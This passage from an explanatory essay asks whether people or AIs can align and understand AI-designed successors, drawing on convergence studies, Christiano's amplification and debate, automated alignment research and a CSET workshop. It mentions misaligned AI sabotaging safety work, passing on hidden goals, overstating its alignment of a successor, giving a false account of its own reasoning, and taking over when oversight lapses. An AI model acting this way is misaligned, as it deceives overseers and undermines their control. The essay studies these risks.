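To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their captions, and measured the similarity again many times. They took τ, a score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, as the new zero:

corrected score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative

If τ is 0.6, an observed similarity of 0.7 becomes 0.25. A test of the correction used 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairs of models, each with one vision model and one language model. The correction reduced the correlation between one standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with model size.

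A measure of local similarity held up much better. For each picture, it finds the ten nearest pictures according to the vision model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model, then counts how many of those pictures and captions match. Random networks would agree about 1% of the time (10/1,023). This measure's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly agree on which things are neighbors but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that comparing the two kinds of measure changes two things at once, since the overall measures look beyond near neighbors and also depend on exact geometry. Agreement about neighbors would still be useful to a researcher studying an unfamiliar AI. She could learn that an activation belongs with texts about nurses, even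 if she couldn't place it precisely among them.

Models also seem to become less alike as they move from reading a problem to answering it. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models from 8 families on 800 reasoning problems. They split each model's layers at the first point where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average similarity was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Except in mathematics, the models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on those that most got right.

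These figures come from the measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, and 800 problems is few for models with thousands of activations per layer. Usama and Chang's own check shows the same problem, with untrained networks scoring 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. The high similarity before the decision may therefore owe little to learning. The later drop is harder to explain by inflation, because all of a model's layers have the same width. If the drop is real, findings about how one model reads a question may transfer better than findings about how it decides what to do, and the findings about decisions matter more for alignment.

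Similar structure also doesn't guarantee similar meaning, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues. Two networks might both group photographs of wolves together, one because of the animals and the other because of the snow behind them. The groups would match until the networks were given a photograph of a wolf without snow. Even networks whose representations have the same meaning might have different goals, just as two chess players can see the board the same way while each tries to beat the other.

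### How far the evidence reaches

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that representations converge "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what they converge to, which makes it hard to predict which other systems would converge too. The artificial networks in these comparisons learned by gradient descent, mostly from text and pictures that people made. Usama and Chang cite work from 2025 that found that overlap in data and tasks is one cause of convergence. If so, a successor that learned from very different data might share less with current models than another transformer does.

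The human brain is the nearest thing to an outside test, because it differs from language models in both its substrate and how it learns. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if models and brains both approach an ideal representation of reality, models should resemble brains more closely as they grow and improve. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* includes brains in its evidence for convergence. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so some of the resemblance may come from the text instead of the world it describes.

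An AI that learned mainly from the results of its own actions, as Byrnes expects, would be a more independent test. Sharing a physical world with people might be enough to give it similar concepts of objects and places. But *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that convergence among models that predict the effects of actions was still largely unexplored. Researchers can't yet assume they could translate such an AI's activations into those of a language model.

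## If AIs design the successor, must people still understand it?

Researchers might not need to translate a successor's activations themselves. A design that no person understands could be clear to the AI that made it, as Agent-5 is to Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. If that AI shared people's goals, it could study the successor, align it and tell people whether to trust it. People would then have to align only the first AI in the chain, which would probably be a language model much like today's.

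### Getting only the first step right

Tim Hua gives two reasons for working on language models. He expects much of the research to apply directly to new kinds of AI, and he thinks language models will probably help build whatever replaces them. An aligned model could help train the new AI and monitor what it does, while a misaligned one might sabotage the work or pass its own goals on to the new AI. Hua adds that, besides not scheming, the model has to do its best on problems where nobody can easily check the answer, and it must not claim to have aligned its successor when it doesn't know. He concedes that better-aligned models might also speed up the arrival of the new AI.

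*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes how the chain might begin. AIs about as capable as people first build a successor only slightly more capable than themselves. Aligning it is close to the problem people have just solved, so the AIs might reuse the same recipe of training the successor to follow instructions on hard tasks and relying on it to generalize well by default. They could also do more alignment research in a few months than the field has done so far. However, a new learning algorithm might change how the successor generalizes by default, so the recipe is safest when the successor resembles its predecessor.

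Paul Christiano described a more detailed scheme, iterated amplification, in a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours. Several copies of the current AI, perhaps 20, judge the behavior of a version that is one small training step ahead of them. Each copy is slightly less capable than the new version, but together they might judge it well. As the AI improves, the human overseer does less. Christiano reported two common objections. The first is that organizing 20 AIs into a team that is aligned and smarter than any one of them may require solving the whole problem first. The second is that nobody knew how to ensure that the new version would behave well in situations unlike its training. The scheme also relies on small steps, and a newly designed architecture may not be a small step from any existing one.

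Claude agents have worked on a small version of this problem, in the trial where they did much better than two human researchers at getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent per hour, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical. But both the weaker and stronger models were small Qwen language models, so the trial gives little evidence about supervising an AI of a different kind.

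Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to give AIs a growing part in their safety work. She thinks the companies first have to find a way to rely on what the AIs produce, because otherwise people will either check everything and slow the work down, or stop checking and give the AIs the power to take over. Her interviewer, Wiblin, noted that no company had committed to using a particular share of its AI labor for safety. In June 2026 the founder of Resolution, a new safety nonprofit, told Wiblin's colleague Tom Reed that the companies' plans could work but that nobody had a strong argument that they would.

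### Telling sound research from research that looks sound

In 2025 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published a post about marginal progress that drew a long dispute in the comments. A critic objected that the post treated every field as having one big central problem that needs a new idea. Most work in machine learning, the critic wrote, improves parts that fit together easily, such as data, optimizers and chips, and even a large change like Mamba can keep most components of earlier architectures. A defender answered that small improvements are enough in deep learning only because someone has already solved its central problem. The defender thought a change of paradigm in AI safety was certain to come before superintelligence and would make much of the earlier work useless.

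The critic thought AIs might take over the research before that happened, and could then deal with the new paradigm themselves. The defender replied that this would produce "slop", work that looks fine on a shallow review but isn't. For example, an AI might give its developers a method for aligning successors that passes every test on transformers, and the developers might want to use it on a successor that isn't a transformer. Unless they understand which findings hold across changes of design, they can only trust the AI's claim that the method will work.

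The critic answered that people could judge the AI researcher instead of its research. If an AI had shown good judgment in other work, they might trust it with alignment without confirming for themselves that its methods generalize. The defender thought this was circular. To hand over the work safely, people would first need to be able to recognize slop and to know that the AI's more powerful descendants would stay aligned too, and anyone who could do both would already have solved the hardest part of the problem.

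People trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow. A patient who knows no anatomy can choose a surgeon by her record, but only because it is obvious when an operation goes badly wrong and other surgeons can review her work. An AI aligning the first successor of a new kind would have no such record. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why that record would be hard to build. Researchers can't safely put a powerful AI where it could cause serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to study substitutes for that situation. Their research will then contain systematic errors that nobody detects, whether it is done by people or by AIs trained on human data. A body of research could therefore conclude that a dangerous AI is safe even though no AI tried to deceive anyone. Some of the arguments may also be too difficult for any person to check.

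AIs that do research do better where success is easy to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce problems such as deception and flattery one at a time, and measured each fix against benchmarks chosen in advance. Developers could test an AI intended for alignment work in a similar way, by planting a flaw in an unfamiliar system and seeing whether the AI found it. This would give the AI some of the track record that the surgeon has, but only on flaws that somebody has already thought of.

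The critic and the defender disagreed less about the distant future. The critic granted that an AI running on a computer the size of a planet would very likely use something other than machine learning. But the critic thought developers might first reach AI far beyond human ability by scaling up machine learning, and could stick with it even if another design were more competitive, so that the existing tools still worked. The critic guessed that careful use of current methods could reduce the risk of handing over to superintelligence to perhaps 25% or lower. The defender thought it very unlikely that anyone would refuse every chance to change paradigm. So the critic's plan depends partly on restraint. If developers or their AIs switch designs early, people will face the defender's problem while they are still responsible for the work.

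### An AI may not understand its successor either

Both assumed that the AI would at least know what it was building. *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI* questions this with a story about an AI that began as a large transformer and wants to make paperclips. It has rented faster hardware but can't use it fully because its network is the wrong shape, so it needs a successor. It can convert its weights to the new form, which usually does little harm, and then train the result to favor paperclips. When it inspects the new network, it finds a cluster of neurons that seems to represent paperclips and to make the network rate a situation more highly, but it understands the rest only vaguely. Its ability to copy itself gives it an advantage over people building AI, but it still can't be sure that its successor wants paperclips.

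Current models give some reason to take this seriously. Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59, but when researchers asked how, it described a method it hadn't used. A more capable AI could study its own weights, as Agent-4 does, instead of relying on its impressions. But it would start with much the same tools as human researchers and have to make the same kind of progress.

Small risks also add up over a long chain. If each redesign preserves the AI's goals with probability 0.99, the chance that the goals survive n redesigns is

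0.99ⁿ

If each redesign carries a 1% risk of failure, the chance of avoiding failure is about 90% after 10 redesigns, 50% after 69 and 37% after 100. This assumes that the AIs never get better at redesigning safely. If the risk started at 1% and halved with every redesign, the total risk would stay below 2% however many redesigns followed (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …). People who want to align only the first AI are in effect betting that the risk will shrink in roughly this way. The essay gives a reason to doubt that it will, because rivals may leave no time for care. In the story, the AI devises a checking procedure that takes two days, then discovers less cautious competitors and has to release its successor within two hours.

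One commenter replied that an AI which can't align messy designs shouldn't build them. The essay's author answered that designs vary in how interpretable they are, and that an AI limited to the most interpretable ones would lose some efficiency, a loss that might never disappear entirely. The loss is currently enormous, as OpenAI found with its interpretable sparse networks. Another commenter expected it to shrink, because sparse networks could eventually be faster as well as easier to verify. The author thought this was possible but not inevitable.

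When an AI says it understands the successor it has designed, that claim needs testing. People could ask the AI to predict where the successor will fail, then run the successor and check the predictions, even if they can't follow the reasoning behind them. Accurate predictions would be evidence that the AI understands the design, but not that it would honestly report the failures that matter most.

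### Christiano's dilemma

An AI might understand its design and give a correct reason for it that no person can follow. Christiano's example in the 80,000 Hours interview was an AI that wants to build a particle accelerator in a certain way and makes an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or they can refuse because they don't understand it, "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things" the AI could do for them.

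It is often reasonable to approve an accelerator design that people don't understand, because physicists can switch the machine on and find out whether it works. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. Neither safeguard is available for a successor AI, because nobody can state everything it should do precisely enough for a computer to check, and by the time people find out whether it works, it may be too late to switch it off.

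Refusing is also harder than it sounds, because a developer who turns down every design she can't follow may lose to one who doesn't. Christiano thought this competitive pressure was, in some sense, the only reason there was a problem. Even without competition, he guessed that perhaps a third of the problem would remain, because people want the benefits soon.

He proposed debate as a solution. One AI recommends a design, a second AI attacks it, and a person judges after the two have replied to each other. The person never has to examine the whole argument. Suppose the case for a design rests on 10 claims, each of those rests on 10 more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level has a million claims, but the critic can choose the weakest claim at each level and lead the judge to a flaw in six steps. If a capable critic can't win by any route, the judge has some reason to think the whole argument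 is sound.

Christiano said at the time that it was an open question whether debate works. The judge might be biased, but he worried more that even with an unbiased judge, debate might favor answers that are easy to defend over answers that are true. Human experience was not very encouraging either, since experts can often settle a dispute in front of someone who knows slightly less than they do, but have a poor record when the gap is large. If it worked, debate would let people reject a bad design without giving up every design they can't follow. But they would know only that the designs they accepted had survived the attacks, and would have little idea how those designs worked.

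### Watching how much people still understand

Developers could gradually lose their understanding without deciding to give it up. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants expected human oversight to decline as AIs did more of the research. People could in principle supervise the AIs closely, but they already find it hard to understand everything current AIs produce, and further automation would probably leave them with less readable output and less time to read it.

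How far this goes depends on what happens to the work that AIs can't do. Toner and colleagues describe four possibilities:

| Course of automation | What happens | People's part in the research |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AIs overcome each obstacle, and productivity rises 10, 100, then 1,000 times | Involvement and understanding fall toward zero |
| Fizzle | AIs do more and more of the research, but discoveries become too hard to sustain the acceleration | Shrinks, but AI capabilities level off early |
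| Bottleneck | AIs speed up some tasks but can't do others | People stay closely involved |
| Expanding work | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AIs can't yet do | People stay central, even if progress is very fast |

The bottleneck case follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If AIs speed up a fraction f of the work by a factor s, the overall speedup is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

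If AIs do 90% of the work 100 times faster but people still have to do the other 10% at the usual speed, the whole project goes only about 9 times faster. The project can't proceed without those people, but they may know little about the rest of the work, so their involvement doesn't guarantee that they understand the design.

The participants disagreed about which course was likely. Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle this in advance, but they still recommend collecting it. Useful signs include how often people review the AIs' work, how many improvements would merit first authorship for an AI, and how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. Companies could report these to the government in detail and to the public in outline. Special whistleblower protections would help when employees see something alarming but legal.

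The workshop didn't settle on strong policy recommendations, because the participants were so uncertain about how automation would proceed. The reported details could also reveal trade secrets. A legal duty to report might make companies' lawyers more cautious and end the informal sharing that some participants from government valued, and fixed requirements could soon be out of date. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment in 2026 show how much a company may hold back even when it cooperates. Reporting would also preserve only outsiders' knowledge of what is happening inside the companies. Outsiders could learn that nobody there understands the next design, but the reports wouldn't help anyone understand it.

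### Doing the research together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), at Meta's AI research laboratory, propose that developers build AIs to work with human researchers instead of replacing them. People and AIs would choose problems, invent methods, design experiments and analyze failures together. Developers would measure how well an AI collaborates and train it to collaborate better, as they have done with coding.

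Weston and Foerster expect joint research by people and AIs to be safer than leaving AIs to improve themselves, because people could steer the work at every step and learn from it. This should also make the final design less unfamiliar to people. They expect joint research to be faster too, because people and AIs are good at different things.

They offer no experiment to support the claim about speed, and later evidence is mixed. Anthropic still finds that people are better at choosing what to work on. But in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, starting the agents with ideas written by people did not improve their results. Those tasks had clear benchmarks, so people may still contribute more where the goal is vague.

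If AIs do become better at every part of the research, keeping people involved will slow it down. Suppose AIs working alone could make ten sound changes to a design in a day, and a human team needs a day to understand each one. A company that insisted on understanding them all would move at a tenth of the speed. It could study only the important changes, but it might have to ask the AI which ones those were. Weston and Foerster accept that successful joint research would still end in a superintelligence able to improve itself. People would understand that system better for having helped build it, but they might not understand the one it built next.
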